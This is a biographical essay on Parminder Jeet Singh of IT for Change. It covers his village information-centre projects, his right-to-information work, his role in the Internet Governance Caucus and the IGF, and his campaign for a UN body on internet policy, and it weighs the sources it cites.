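# Parminder Jeet Singh: his career at IT for Change and in global internet, data and AI policy

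## His background and the building of IT for Change

Parminder Jeet Singh is an Indian researcher and campaigner on digital policy. For many years he was an executive director of IT for Change, a non-profit organisation in Bengaluru that works on digital technology and social justice. According to the World Economic Forum's *Parminder Jeet Singh*, he has also advised the UN's main forum on internet policy, sat on two UN committees and served on an Indian government committee on data. He matters to debates on digital policy mostly because he has argued since the mid-2000s that democratic public institutions, rather than companies and a few powerful states, should make the rules for the internet, with developing countries having a full say.

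The argument goes back to the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in two parts, in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Governments could not agree on who should oversee the internet. They created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting where governments, companies and civil society groups discuss internet policy without making binding decisions. They also agreed on a phrase, "enhanced cooperation", for a process that would let governments deal with international public policy on the internet on an equal footing, but they left open how it would work in practice. Many participants in a later UN consultation thought the IGF made a separate process unnecessary. Singh and his colleagues thought governments had plainly called for one in Tunis. IT for Change's *Part 1*, a text from about 2013 nominating him to a UN working group, sets out their case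 at length.

This stems from a dispute about multistakeholder governance, in which companies, technical bodies and civil society take part in policy-making alongside governments. Few people object to companies giving their opinions, so the dispute is mostly about whether they should have a hand in the decisions. In IT for Change's *Annual Report 2009-2010*, which Singh edited, the directors wrote that the practice had become a means for "open and blatant involvement of big businesses" in making policy, where businesses had once lobbied behind the scenes. They also conceded that governments had been preoccupied with keeping their own controls over society and had neglected other public interests. That concession matters because fear of state control is a large part of why people defend the multistakeholder model.

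### Director or founder

IT for Change's biographies of Singh do not mention his education or any work he did before he joined. One mentions a curriculum vitae, but there appears to be no public copy.

The date he joined is also uncertain. IT for Change dates its own establishment, as a society under Karnataka law, to 2000. ICANN's *Parminder Jeet Singh*, a short statement for the body that coordinates the internet's domain names, describes the organisation as active in the field "since 2004". The earliest work by Singh in these sources is from 2005. Isis International's *Parminder Jeet Singh*, an author page from a feminist publisher, has a text of his from that year on internet governance at the WSIS, and IT for Change includes a research project of March 2005 among his writings. He was therefore very probably there by early 2005, and possibly sooner.

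IT for Change's *Directors*, an old staff page, calls Anita Gurumurthy a "founding member" and Gurumurthy Kasinathan "founder", but lists Singh only as executive director. The omission seems deliberate, because his entry does call him a "founding member" of a different group, a global network on internet rights. IT for Change's more recent *ITfC Leadership Team* still describes Anita Gurumurthy as a founding member and calls Kasinathan a "co-founder", but Singh had left by then.

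The nomination text of about 2013 is better evidence because it was written to build up his standing, yet it doesn't call him a founder. Isis International introduced him as "a director". In his profile for IGF's *WS 134 Organising an Internet Social Forum* (2015), Singh wrote "I work with IT for Change". These sources don't prove that he was absent in 2000, but they support calling him a "long-serving executive director" rather than a founder.

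IT for Change's annual report for 2008-09 lists Singh and Gurumurthy as executive directors and Kasinathan as director, and the arrangement was still the same in 2020-21. In 2009-10 all three also sat ex officio on the governing board, alongside nine other members.

They divided the work by subject. Singh led the work on government reform, internet governance and community informatics (local communities' use of digital tools for their own purposes). He was also the organisation's main representative at global internet meetings. Gurumurthy led research on democracy and gender, and later on data and AI. Kasinathan, who had worked for Oracle Financial Services and the Azim Premji Foundation, ran the education programme. Nandini Chami, now deputy director, works on research and policy, especially digital rights and women's rights, and supports the organisation's field centre.

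The division of work was not strict. IT for Change's list of his writings, *Parminder Jeet Singh*, shows that he and Gurumurthy assessed the Tunis summit together in the *Economic & Political Weekly* in March 2006, and that he wrote with Kasinathan on internet governance and development the following year. It also includes a 2021 chapter by Singh, Gurumurthy and Chami. This joint work makes it hard to credit him alone with an idea that the organisation published as "we", as it does throughout its annual reports.

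### Who should own a village internet centre

Singh's work in India began with villages. He helped set up Prakriye, IT for Change's field centre in Mysuru district, and led it for many years before Gurumurthy took over. Its staff objected that outsiders designed most technology projects for the poor and then brought them to villages. They wanted grassroots groups, especially collectives of marginalised women, to decide what the technology was for.

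The first large attempt was Mahiti Manthana, Kannada for "churning of information", which Prakriye ran with the women's organisation Mahila Samakhya Karnataka from 2005 to 2009. According to an early IT for Change account of its programmes, the project relied on radio and video because many people in the area could not read. Singh was a coordinator of a field project with women's collectives, almost certainly this one. UNDP, the UN's development agency, listed Mahiti Manthana in an evaluation document as a women's empowerment project under IT for Change. The listing is outside confirmation that the project existed, but not evidence that it worked.

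This led to the Namma Mahiti Kendras ("our information centres"), where women could find out about welfare schemes and claim what the state owed them. A young woman, the *sakhi*, looked after each centre. IT for Change (2014) dates the model to 2006 and places the centres in two blocks of the district, Hunsur and H.D. Kote. A later count in IT for Change's *Prakriye* gives seven centres, covering 500 women from 80 collectives in 40 villages. The programme is small, and these figures measure its reach, not how many women obtained a pension or ration card they would otherwise have missed.

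While Prakriye was starting up, IT for Change also looked at much larger schemes. It carried out three case studies to explore community ownership and, through it, how to design and finance such projects: the Akshaya centres in Kerala, the rural e-Seva kiosks in Andhra Pradesh, and the work of n-Logue, TeNet and the DHAN Foundation in Tamil Nadu (IT for Change, 2005). The research was for UNDP, as part of a WSIS task force on financing, so Singh's interests in village kiosks and UN summits had a common origin. According to IT for Change's *Parminder Jeet Singh*, he co-authored a 2008 paper that counted the summit's failure to set up a financing mechanism among its bad outcomes.

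Singh stated the view he took from this period most clearly in a 2007 paper for the IGF's plenary on access in Rio de Janeiro. He argued that neither financial considerations nor demand can drive technology projects for poor people, because access directly affects whether people who lack information can develop at all. If that is right, a village centre should not be judged by whether its fees cover its costs, any more than a village school should. The following year he made the case in terms of rights in a paper for a UN forum in Kuala Lumpur on innovative funding.

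Meanwhile, India's government was taking a nearly opposite approach with its Common Service Centres, part of the National e-Governance Plan, which were to bring public services to rural areas through companies and their local franchisees. IT for Change sent researchers to Andhra Pradesh and Gujarat in 2009-10 to see how the scheme was working. According to the official website, the centres covered a good part of rural India, but the researchers found little on the ground to match this. In some places the computers were still in their boxes, and everyone involved seemed to be waiting for someone else to begin. Franchisees knew little about their duties to the public, and the centres had no apparent links with community organisations or elected village bodies.

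At the government's request, IT for Change then wrote a paper for the Department of Information Technology. It proposed a second programme of centres, owned by community organisations, that would run alongside the franchise centres rather than replace them. It also suggested how to divide public services between the two kinds of centre and how to fund the new ones.

The fieldwork is decent evidence that the franchise scheme had started badly, but much weaker evidence for the general claim. The researchers saw two states early in the rollout, and a muddled first year does not show that a franchise must fail, still less that community ownership would do better across a country as large as India. Prakriye's own centres do not settle the question, because they ran on grants, at first from UNDP and Canada's International Development Research Centre, then from a UN Women fund and an Indian government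 mission. A defender of the commercial model would ask what happens to the centres when the grants stop.

Singh's position implied a need for permanent public funding, and his next study reached roughly that conclusion. He led it for the Karnataka Knowledge Commission, a state advisory body, between January and August 2011, to examine whether the state should set up community knowledge centres in rural areas. The team did participatory research with villagers in Mandya and Koppal districts and consulted development workers in Koppal and Mysore. It also reviewed several telecentre projects and older public efforts to spread knowledge, including farm extension services, adult education and libraries. According to IT for Change's *Exploring an institutional model for Community Knowledge Centres*, the main finding was that such centres need autonomy in how they run, money and guidance from a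 dedicated state agency, and clear accountability to both local people and the state.

This finding was close to what IT for Change already believed. Its annual report for 2009-10, written before the study began, announced a plan to engage with the Commission to influence the model for the centres. The finding may still be correct, but the researchers were not neutral when they began. The Commission accepted the study in January 2012 and recommended that the state government set up the centres, with the rural development department in charge.

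### The right to information

India's Right to Information Act of 2005 lets citizens demand information from public bodies. Section 4 also requires those bodies to publish a good deal of information without being asked, which officials call *suo motu* or proactive disclosure. Singh wrote in August 2006 that such rights often exist in law but remain out of reach for people who lack money or legal help. Proactive disclosure partly solves this problem because nobody has to file a request.

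IT for Change also argued that, while paper records are expensive to copy and distribute, a department that already holds a record digitally can put it online for almost nothing. The organisation concluded that keeping such a record offline amounts to censorship. It developed this argument within the Open Net Initiative, a research network that usually studied censorship and surveillance.

In 2008-09, IT for Change studied Andhra Pradesh's online records for the national rural employment scheme. Most people seeking work under the scheme were illiterate and too poor to go online themselves, so they got the information through community organisations, which had come to treat looking up and explaining the records as an important part of their job. A second study, in Karnataka the following year, covered officials. They mostly agreed that they ought to publish information, and most departments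 already had websites and digital documents, but the officials had no clear idea of an office routine for publishing it.

In May 2011 the central government set up a task force on Section 4, with IT for Change as one of five non-governmental members. Singh's staff biography credits him with helping to produce the resulting report. The minutes of the first meeting, which the retired government auditor Krishna (2011) circulated in *Task Force constituted for effective implementation of Section 4 of the RTI*, show that his colleague Kasinathan attended for IT for Change and took charge of the sub-group on digital publication. Singh led the organisation's work on governance and may well have done a good deal behind the scenes, but the minutes don't show how much.

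As part of the sub-group's work, IT for Change held a consultation in Bengaluru with 16 local organisations and Karnataka's information commissioner, J.S. Virupakshaiah. According to a report from *The Hindu*, copied to a mailing list in rti4empowerment's *Fw* (2011), its main demands were that websites carry the information that most concerns ordinary citizens, in language they can follow, and that senior officials answer for failures along with the junior officer who handles requests. IT for Change then ran the digital track of the task force's national workshop, according to its own *Task Force for the Effective Implementation of Section 4 of the RTI*.

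The government issued guidelines based on the report almost a year after the task force submitted it, as the journalist Pratap Vikram Singh (2013) noted in *Transparent govt online*. The Department of Personnel & Training's *Guidelines on suo motu disclosure under Section 4 of the RTI Act* (2013) came out on 15 April 2013, with a full chapter on digital publication. Some of that chapter resembles what Kasinathan had asked for at the first meeting. He wanted open standards and detailed data that other people could reuse, and the guidelines tell departments to use open data formats and to consider transparency when they design their systems. He had also wanted all information on websites, but the chair, Rajeev Kapoor, held that the internet could not be the only channel, and the guidelines still recommend wall paintings for village councils. The guidelines present Andhra Pradesh's employment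 records as a model of automatic updating. Venkatesh Nayak, from another organisation, had praised those records at the first meeting, so not every digital idea came from IT for Change.

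## Coordinating civil society and advising the Internet Governance Forum

Four months after the Tunis summit, Singh and Gurumurthy argued in *Framing a Global Information Society Discourse* that the summit had failed badly on development but had made a useful start on internet governance.

On development, they complained mostly about money. Some of the poorest countries, especially in Africa, had hoped that rich governments would help pay for their networks, but those governments promised nothing specific. Singh and Gurumurthy were also troubled that delegates never discussed whether basic connectivity is an ordinary service, to be left to the market, or a public good that governments should fund. This was in dispute within both rich and poor countries at the time. Andhra Pradesh wanted to connect every village at a regulated $2.30 a month per connection and ran into trouble with telecoms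 regulators. In the US, where more than 300 municipalities provided public connections, many state governments were threatening to ban the practice.

On internet governance, the summit kept the existing arrangements, including US control of the root zone file, the master file of the domain name system. But the European Union had broken with the US over that control late in the negotiations, and Singh and Gurumurthy thought the split had made later change possible. They had high hopes for the IGF, where they expected governments, companies and civil society to debate as equals and then present recommendations. But the IGF takes no votes and passes no resolutions, as Raboy, Landry and Shtern (2010) describe in *Digital Solidarities, Communication Policy and Multi-stakeholder Global Governance*.

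Singh was wary of multistakeholder forums at this stage but did not oppose them. He and Gurumurthy wrote that the presence of civil society had often given cover for a bigger role for companies, and that talk of stakeholders had sometimes weakened the UN. They still called civil society's gains "real and significant" and wanted to use them as a precedent at the World Trade Organization. Their explanation of why the summit achieved so little is less convincing. They mostly blamed the US and its allies, yet admitted that the summit never had a clear problem to solve and that civil society was too divided to press for much.

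In a companion piece, *Mapping an ignored agenda*, Gurumurthy and Singh (2006) complained that attention to internet governance had crowded out development. In the full text from Isis International, they warned that an internet built in response to market demand would spread along existing lines of inequality. Singh nevertheless spent much of the next few years on internet governance, which he and Gurumurthy described as the only area where the summit had left follow-up machinery of any strength.

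### The Internet Governance Caucus

He did much of this work through the Internet Governance Caucus, the main global civil society network on the subject. It began in February 2003 at a preparatory meeting for the Geneva summit and worked mainly through a mailing list, which had over 230 members by July 2005, according to the Civil Society Internet Governance Caucus' *Initial Reactions to the WGIG Report* (2005). Its members often disagreed about what they wanted. In September 2005 the caucus called on the US to give up its special role over the domain name system, but did not want a new intergovernmental body to oversee domain names and IP addresses (Civil Society Internet Governance Caucus, 2005). Singh and IT for Change, however, later campaigned for a UN body on internet policy.

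At first the caucus had no formal rules. Anyone could join the list, and the caucus chose its coordinators and approved its statements by "rough consensus", meaning general agreement without unanimity. This method has a weakness, because somebody has to declare that a consensus exists. Milton Mueller, an internet governance specialist, objected that rough consensus removes the need to persuade a minority (quoted in Malcolm 2008, *Multi-Stakeholder Governance and the Internet Governance Forum*).

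The method broke down publicly in February 2005. Y.J. Park, a founder and former coordinator of the caucus, complained that a group from OECD countries, all heavily involved in ICANN, had formed a clique around the coordinators. Park said they were dismissing the positions of developing-country governments in favour of views friendlier to business. The coordinators felt wronged because nobody had set the limits they were accused of overstepping. Mueller, who had different politics, also told CircleID that the caucus had been "too much of a small clique" and too timid.

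The caucus spent much of 2006 writing a charter. The hardest question was who counted as a member. More than 400 people subscribed to the list by then, but only a few dozen had ever been active at one time, and many of the others were probably government or company delegates who wanted to follow the discussion. The caucus decided to let people vote if they declared themselves members. As Raboy and colleagues recount, 67 people had voted when the ballot closed on 2 October, and 95% of them approved the charter. From then on, only members could choose coordinators or approve statements, but anyone could still join the list's discussions.

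IT for Change calls Singh the caucus's first elected co-coordinator. Jeanette Hofmann and Adam Peake had coordinated it before him, in 2005. The charter set the procedure for elections, so he almost certainly took office after October 2006. His term ended in 2008. IT for Change doesn't give the date of his election or name his co-coordinator.

Much of the job was finding words that people with very different politics could all accept. IT for Change credits Singh with many texts that the caucus adopted by consensus, even though he had strong views on most of the subjects. This is his employer's judgment, but it has some outside support. When he sought a seat on another UN working group a few years later, the caucus backed him, according to IT for Change's *List of organisations and individuals supporting the nomination of Parminder Jeet Singh*. It probably would not have done so if most of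 its active members had thought him a bad coordinator. Raboy and colleagues report objections to proposals from this period, but none to how he ran the caucus.

Fouad Bajwa, a member of both the reformed caucus and the IGF's advisory group, also later praised the caucus for its openness. He cited it as an example to another network that was considering a separate mailing list for its leaders, arguing in *IRP Digest, Vol 11, Issue 28* that elected leaders should work where everyone else can see them. He was praising the caucus as a whole, so Singh can take only part of the credit.

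### Adviser to the chair

In 2008 Singh also became a Special Advisor to the chair of the IGF, a post that IT for Change says he held for three years. This role is different from membership of the Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG), which plans the programme of each forum.

The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, set up the MAG in May 2006 and appointed its members. The caucus used numbers from the Irish, British and US lotteries to draw a five-member nominating committee from a pool of volunteers, so that nobody could accuse the coordinators of choosing their friends. The committee cut 28 nominees to 15, and the UN accepted five of them. Civil society received seven of the 46 places, though it had expected ten out of 40.

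Nitin Desai, the chair, asked the advisers to assist him, and they held none of the MAG's 46 places. Singh was probably never a MAG member. When IT for Change nominated him to the UN working group, it listed his posts in detail and would have had good reason to include MAG membership, but it mentioned only the advisory role.

An adviser could have had as much influence as a member. According to Malcolm, MAG meetings usually produced a range of views, and the IGF's secretariat then chose between them or passed them to the Secretary-General. An adviser whom the chair consulted directly could therefore have mattered a good deal. Desai, however, played down the process, describing the MAG's work as mere "fine tuning".

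The post was also open to the objection, which Singh might have made himself, that a chair who picks his own advisers is even less accountable to the groups they come from than the UN is when it chooses MAG members. Malcolm criticised the UN for choosing those members in private and by criteria it never published. Raboy and colleagues thought the first advisers had further reduced civil society's relative weight in 2006. Singh's appointment may have helped to correct this, because he was a coordinator of the caucus in the same year.

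### Enhanced cooperation at Hyderabad

Singh's best-documented lobbying concerned enhanced cooperation, the process for governments that the Tunis summit had left vague. The organisers of the first IGF, in Athens in 2006, had kept political oversight of the domain name system off the agenda because they feared a row. The following year's forum, in Rio de Janeiro, held a main session on critical internet resources, the shared technical systems the internet depends on. Enhanced cooperation was harder to get onto the agenda because it raised the question of what governments should do about those resources.

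According to IT for Change, it persuaded the caucus to propose a workshop on enhanced cooperation for the 2008 forum in Hyderabad, and Singh argued for it inside and outside the MAG. People who wanted to keep the existing arrangements resisted, and the organisers rejected the workshop. IT for Change says Singh then persuaded some developing countries to back the proposal within the MAG. The subject was eventually given a plenary session, which was more prominent than the workshop he had asked for, and he sat on the panel.

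Raboy and colleagues confirm the main point, writing that one of the caucus's coordinators got a discussion of enhanced cooperation onto the 2008 agenda over objections. They don't name the coordinator, but IT for Change's account makes Singh the obvious candidate.

They describe his opponents differently, however. They say the objections came particularly from others in civil society, who thought the subject too controversial and feared that governments would pull out of the forum. Some of these critics may well have liked the existing arrangements too, but their fear was reasonable, because the IGF depended on the goodwill of its participants. IT for Change leaves out this argument, which makes the dispute look more like a simple contest between reformers and defenders of the status quo.

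Later events mostly supported Singh's view. The 2009 forum in Sharm El Sheikh discussed enhanced cooperation again. In May 2009, China told a consultation that it did not want the IGF to continue beyond its first five years, complaining that merely talking about principles could not solve the problem. At least one important government was losing patience because the forum did too little, while those urging caution had feared nearly the opposite.

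The part about developing countries is harder to check because IT for Change names none of them and the MAG mostly met behind closed doors under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Some governments also had their own reasons for wanting the subject discussed, so they may have needed little persuading from Singh. In November 2008 Hamadoun Touré, head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, complained that the IGF was "going around and around, avoiding the topics". He repeated the criticism when the Hyderabad forum opened in December and refused to apologise for it.

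Raboy and colleagues place Singh and Mueller on a panel about global, regional and national arrangements for internet governance, a wider subject than enhanced cooperation. This is presumably the plenary IT for Change refers to. Several rich countries and companies were then arguing that the roles of governments, business and civil society should vary from one issue to another. Raboy and colleagues say Singh and Mueller expressed civil society's main concern about this well, which was that it first needed to be included in discussions and have a say in decisions.

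That position is awkward to combine with IT for Change's objection to big companies helping to make policy. If civil society groups deserve a voice in decisions, companies can ask why they don't deserve one too. Singh could answer that a group speaking for marginalised people has a better claim than a business protecting its profits, or that a voice in decisions is less than a vote on them. Either answer requires some way to decide whom a civil society group really speaks for, and in 2006 the caucus had found it hard to settle even who its own members were.

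When Singh's term as co-coordinator ended in 2008, the internet governance scholar Wolfgang Kleinwächter said in a tribute that the IGF's full acceptance of critical internet resources as a subject "goes also back to Parminder's never ending critical questions". Singh was persistent on the issue, but powerful governments were also pressing it. Malcolm notes that the secretariat's draft agenda for Rio left domain names and addresses out of the plenary sessions, despite complaints from many participants, until China demanded their inclusion. Raboy and colleagues point to Brazil, the host in Rio, which had pushed for international oversight during the WSIS. Farewell tributes tend to be generous, and IT for Change chose to quote this one in a nomination, but it is a named colleague's account of a specific contribution.

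### Internet rights and the reform of the forum

Singh's other work at the IGF was on human rights. At the Athens forum, IT for Change started a "dynamic coalition" (an informal working group open to anyone at the IGF) on a framework of principles for the internet. That coalition later merged with one on internet rights to form the Internet Rights and Principles coalition. The merged coalition chose its steering committee by online vote in December 2009 (Company Pérez, 2009, *IRP-DC elections results*), and IT for Change lists Singh as a committee member a few years later.

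The coalition produced a Charter of Internet Rights and Principles and a shorter list of ten principles. IT for Change says that Singh played an important part in both, but doesn't identify any passage as his. He held that social and economic rights matter as much as civil and political ones, so civil society should care about whether people can get online as well as about censorship and surveillance. He had made the same argument about village centres, and now put it in terms of international human rights. IT for Change accordingly held a workshop at Hyderabad on a right to access the internet.

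The Internet Rights and Principles Coalition lasted, while many other dynamic coalitions did little between annual meetings and some collapsed. It still asks candidates for co-chair how they would take the charter forward, according to its *IRPC Steering Committee (IRPC-SC) Elections*. The charter is therefore one of the more durable things Singh worked on in these years, though it is not binding.

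He was less successful with a proposal to make human rights the overall theme of the IGF. IT for Change credits him with a leading part in developing it with the rights coalition while he was co-coordinator, but doesn't mention the outcome. Raboy and colleagues report that the MAG rejected proposals to make human rights a main theme in 2009 as too controversial, and that some prominent civil society figures had also warned against subjects that might drive governments away. Singh had overcome the same worry about enhanced cooperation the year before with the support of developing-country governments, but there is no sign that he had comparable government support for human rights.

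By then the IGF was nearing the end of its first five-year mandate. It relied on voluntary donations, many developing countries could not afford to take part properly, and participants spent much of their energy arguing about the forum's procedures. The UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), which follows up on the WSIS, created a working group on improvements to the forum, and Singh took one of the group's five civil society seats.

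Before the group could start, governments had to agree on the status of its non-governmental participants. IT for Change says that Singh was instrumental in breaking a deadlock over this at a CSTD meeting in 2010. If so, he helped secure the terms on which he and the other four took part. IT for Change does not say what he proposed, what the group recommended or which of its ideas were his.

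## The campaign for a UN body on internet policy

By 2010 Singh wanted governments to begin enhanced cooperation, the process they had promised in Tunis. On 18 May he told the CSTD's annual session in Geneva that it should have started in early 2006. IT for Change reports that he described it as distinct from the IGF but complementary to it.

IT for Change claims two results from this session: that it was the first to propose an open UN consultation on enhanced cooperation, and that its "distinct but complementary" wording reached a General Assembly resolution. UN records confirm that the CSTD recommended a consultation (UN Economic and Social Council, 2010) and that governments recognised "two distinct processes" that "may be complementary" in a resolution of December 2010 (UN General Assembly, *Information and communications technologies for development*, 2011).

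The records don't show whose ideas these were. In his 2012 history of the campaign, *Where did the mysterious CIRP come from*, Singh credited developing countries with the wording and said he was mostly leaving out IT for Change's part. A few months later, IT for Change claimed the wording as its own in the text nominating him to a UN working group.

IT for Change also says that Sha Zukang, the UN official who ran the consultation, closed it by saying that the General Assembly had clearly separated the two processes and that he therefore had to act on enhanced cooperation. Sha's published remarks, in *Open consultations on enhanced cooperation on international public policy issues* (2010), include no such statement, and the Assembly adopted its resolution six days after he spoke. He may have departed from his text or had an earlier draft of the resolution in mind. His opening remarks, also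 published by the UN, are closer to IT for Change's account, since they call enhanced cooperation an objective rather than "a theme for general discussion".

### An OECD committee for every country

At the consultation in New York on 14 December 2010, IT for Change asked for a new body on internet policy. It modelled the body on a committee of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. The committee draws up principles and guidelines for those countries. Governments make its decisions, while business, civil society and the technical community each have a self-organised advisory group that sees confidential drafts and comments on them. IT for Change's *A Development Agenda in Internet Governance* proposes that the UN copy this arrangement and open it to all its member states.

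The choice of model was clever, because OECD governments could hardly object to a method they used themselves. It also reflected a real grievance. Most large internet companies were American, so US law and OECD policies tended to spread to countries that had no part in writing them. But the OECD's members are fairly similar, and nearly all are democracies. A committee that works well for them might work quite differently if China, Russia and Iran were members.

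IT for Change did not want to give the ITU responsibility for internet policy, although some developing countries thought an existing agency would be easier to use. It argued that rich countries would block discussion of economic and social questions there by saying they fell outside a technical agency's mandate. The ITU was also more closed to outsiders than most UN bodies, and giving it that role would look like an attack on the decentralised way engineers ran the network.

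India, Brazil and South Africa, which work together as IBSA, made a joint statement at the same consultation. IBSA (2010) asked for a formal UN platform where governments could discuss internet policy and make decisions. It also wanted a CSTD working group to consider whether an existing organisation could do this or whether the UN needed a new one.

IT for Change says a Brazilian official acknowledged by email that this statement had taken important elements from its own, but it doesn't quote the email. The claim is plausible, since Singh had worked with Brazil before and later named its government as a backer of his Hyderabad proposal. But the three governments also had their own reasons for the statement, and their leaders had called for more multilateral internet governance in April 2010, a month before Singh's speech to the CSTD. IT for Change also claims to have been the first to ask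 for a CSTD working group, but IBSA asked for one at the same meeting, so little can be concluded from this.

### Rio and India's proposal

Singh thought developing countries were poorly organised on the subject. By his account, IT for Change and a Brazilian diplomat first discussed a joint meeting, Marília Maciel of Rio's Centre for Technology and Society then joined them, and Brazil's Internet Steering Committee provided some money. The seminar took place in Rio on 1 and 2 September 2011. IT for Change names Brazil's foreign ministry as the organiser, so Singh helped initiate the seminar but did not host it.

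On the second day, officials from the three governments met separately and drafted recommendations. Singh says the organisers had not known they would. The text, IBSA (2011), nevertheless presents them as the agreement of a "multistakeholder meeting", which IT for Change later said was wrong. The officials wanted a new UN body to make international internet policy and "integrate and oversee" the organisations running the internet's technical systems, including those that set standards.

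Singh thought "integrate" was a slip made in haste. The slip was damaging because it suggested that the UN would absorb ICANN and the engineers' standards groups. The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, accused the three governments of openly abandoning the internet's distributed model and predicted that their plan had no chance. But it thought they were right to be annoyed that the IGF's leaders had dismissed enhanced cooperation.

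India took its proposal to the General Assembly on 26 October. In *India's proposal for a United Nations Committee for Internet-Related Policies (CIRP)* (2011), Dushyant Singh, an Indian member of parliament, called for a committee of 50 states, elected with regional representation in mind, that would meet in Geneva for two weeks a year. Four advisory groups would make recommendations to it, representing civil society, business, international organisations, and technical and academic experts. The committee would report to the General Assembly and receive funding from the UN budget. A share of domain name fees would go mainly to a research wing.

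Among its seven tasks, the committee would make policy, help governments negotiate treaties, settle disputes, manage crises, and "coordinate and oversee" the technical bodies. The plan no longer used the word "integrate". India said it reflected the common elements of four models that a UN working group had put forward in 2005. That was an exaggeration, since, as Singh himself notes, one of the four largely kept the status quo.

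It is unclear how much of India's proposal came from Singh. The advisory groups resemble the OECD arrangement he had been recommending, and he says the paper IT for Change took to Rio proposed a UN committee of the same name. But the version on IT for Change's website cites a news article from March 2012, five months after India's speech, so it can't confirm that the name was in the paper at Rio. India departed from his model by limiting membership to 50 states, and it took most of the tasks from the 2005 report.

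Singh's statements about his influence varied with the occasion. In October 2012 he defended Indian officials against a suggestion in the *Daily Mail* that a small NGO had led them astray, writing that diplomats in Geneva would laugh at the idea. But when IT for Change wanted a seat for him soon afterwards, it stressed how closely developing-country governments listened to it. Most likely, IT for Change supplied much of the institutional model and helped bring the governments together, while the officials chose the tasks and the timing.

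### Taking the domain name system out of the plan

Singh defended the whole proposal in *India's proposal will help take the web out of U.S. control*, an article for *The Hindu* on 17 May 2012. He argued that the US government already supervised ICANN under a contract, so India was trying to move an existing power rather than create one. This was a fair answer to people who spoke as if nobody had that power. But he described the new supervisor as a body representing all countries equally, when India had asked for a body of 50 countries.

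Five days later, he told the CSTD that India should drop that part of the plan. In *CSTD Session on Enhanced Cooperation on Public Policy Issues* (2012), Singh divided internet governance into the management of critical internet resources and a wider set of social, economic and cultural questions. India's proposed committee was mostly about the wider questions, but nearly all the criticism concerned the management of critical resources.

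On the technical side, he wanted to keep the distributed system and change only who supervised it. ICANN would become an international body, with an agreement protecting it from the laws of its host country. A small group, perhaps of technical and academic people with some link to their governments, would oversee it under narrow rules. He doubted that 50 or 100 governments following normal UN procedure could do this well. To illustrate the risk of the existing arrangement, he pointed to a US court that had accepted a competition case over .xxx, a domain ICANN had approved despite objections from many governments. If ICANN lost, a national court would have overturned a global decision.

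India's committee could then focus on the wider questions, which Singh thought mattered far more. Companies such as Google and Facebook were settling many of these questions on their own.

This was good advice, but it came seven months after India's speech. The Internet Governance Project had already noticed that the speech gave the committee oversight of the technical bodies, but the annex describing the committee did not mention that oversight. If India intended a takeover, the group wrote, it had made "a colossal political blunder".

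By October 2012 India was backing away from the proposed committee. Index on Censorship quoted Rajeev Chandrasekhar, an Indian member of parliament, calling it "a solution in search of a problem". Kaul, in *India changes its internet governance position*, welcomed the government's "more 'nuanced'" line. According to Firstpost's *India's position on UN-CIRP sparks debate*, Govind, a senior official in the electronics and IT department, took part in an Indian panel debate with Singh. Govind still wanted a global mechanism for internet policy, but one that excluded technical and operational matters, which was close to what Singh had advised. IT for Change does not claim that Singh changed the government's mind, and opposition at home may explain the shift just as well. *India's Contribution to Internet Governance* attributes much of the confusion about India's position to differing views within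 the government.

### Two working groups without an agreement

In 2011 the General Assembly declined to create a working group on enhanced cooperation and asked for another open meeting, which took place in May 2012. IT for Change campaigned around that meeting with the support of more than 60 civil society organisations. Singh also briefed delegates at the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. On 21 December 2012 the Assembly asked the chair of the CSTD to set up such a group.

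Singh became one of the working group's five civil society members. IT for Change reported in *Nomination of Parminder Jeet Singh to the UN Working Group* (2013) that 42 organisations and networks backed him, a count that includes IT for Change itself. The Internet Governance Caucus was among them, but many of the others worked on development, women's rights or community media. They included ActionAid, the Third World Network and an Indian farmers' association. The list shows that his case appealed to groups well outside internet policy, but it is weaker evidence of support among specialists.

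IT for Change's closest documented involvement with an intergovernmental body also dates from this period. IT for Change says it wrote a paper on enhanced cooperation for the South Centre in April 2013. Its *Response to the questionnaire issued by CSTD Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* shares whole sentences with another response on its website that was apparently drafted for the South Centre. This shows that IT for Change supplied wording, which is better evidence of influence than a private email, but it doesn't show that the wording persuaded any government.

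The group met between May 2013 and May 2014 but could not agree on a final set of recommendations. According to the CSTD, its chair attributed this to the subject's "complexity and political sensitivity." The commission's secretariat continued the group's survey of policy issues and of gaps in how existing bodies handled them.

On 16 December 2015 Singh spoke by invitation at the UN General Assembly's high-level meeting on the ten years since the WSIS. IT for Change says he argued that the world needed global governance mechanisms to preserve the internet's egalitarian potential. Governments agreed at the meeting to try a second working group, and Singh again took a civil society seat.

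A year later, he gave that group his fullest statement of the plan, *Response to the Questionnaire of CSTD's Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2016). He asked the group to settle, in order, whether there are important international policy issues about the internet, whether all governments can deal with them on an equal footing, and, if not, what mechanism would let them do so. He thought there obviously were such issues, and cited false news in elections, platform work and AI. He also thought governments obviously could not deal with them on an equal footing, because rich countries and large companies were making the rules.

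For the third, he now wanted a full UN agency, comparable to the World Health Organization, because developing countries needed more research and support than a committee could give. Domain name fees could help pay for it. He again recommended deleting the oversight function from India's proposal, though the agency would still develop general policy principles for critical internet resources. It would also help governments negotiate a framework convention, a treaty that sets out principles and procedures first and leaves detailed agreements for later, as the UN's climate convention does.

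Singh also argued that the alternatives were inadequate. The IGF let groups outside government contribute to policy but gave governments no means of making it. Leaving each issue to the UN agency for that sector would miss what platforms, data and algorithms had in common across sectors, and trade negotiators were already filling the policy gap. Most persuasively, he asked which global forum a developing country could turn to if it disliked how a global company handled its people's data.

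Critics could accept that no such forum existed and still doubt that a new agency would help, because governments would bring their disagreements about surveillance, speech and trade with them. The second working group held its last meeting in January 2018 and, like the first, ended without agreed recommendations.

### Governments, companies and the right to decide

The main objection to Singh's plan was that it would give governments too much control. The Internet Governance Project pointed out that in ICANN, governments advise while companies, engineers and civil society develop policy, and that India's proposed committee would have reversed these roles. But the group also rejected the charge that India was seeking direct power to regulate the internet, since the committee would only make recommendations to the General Assembly. This is mostly right, although a committee that helped negotiate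 treaties could eventually produce binding rules for the states that joined them.

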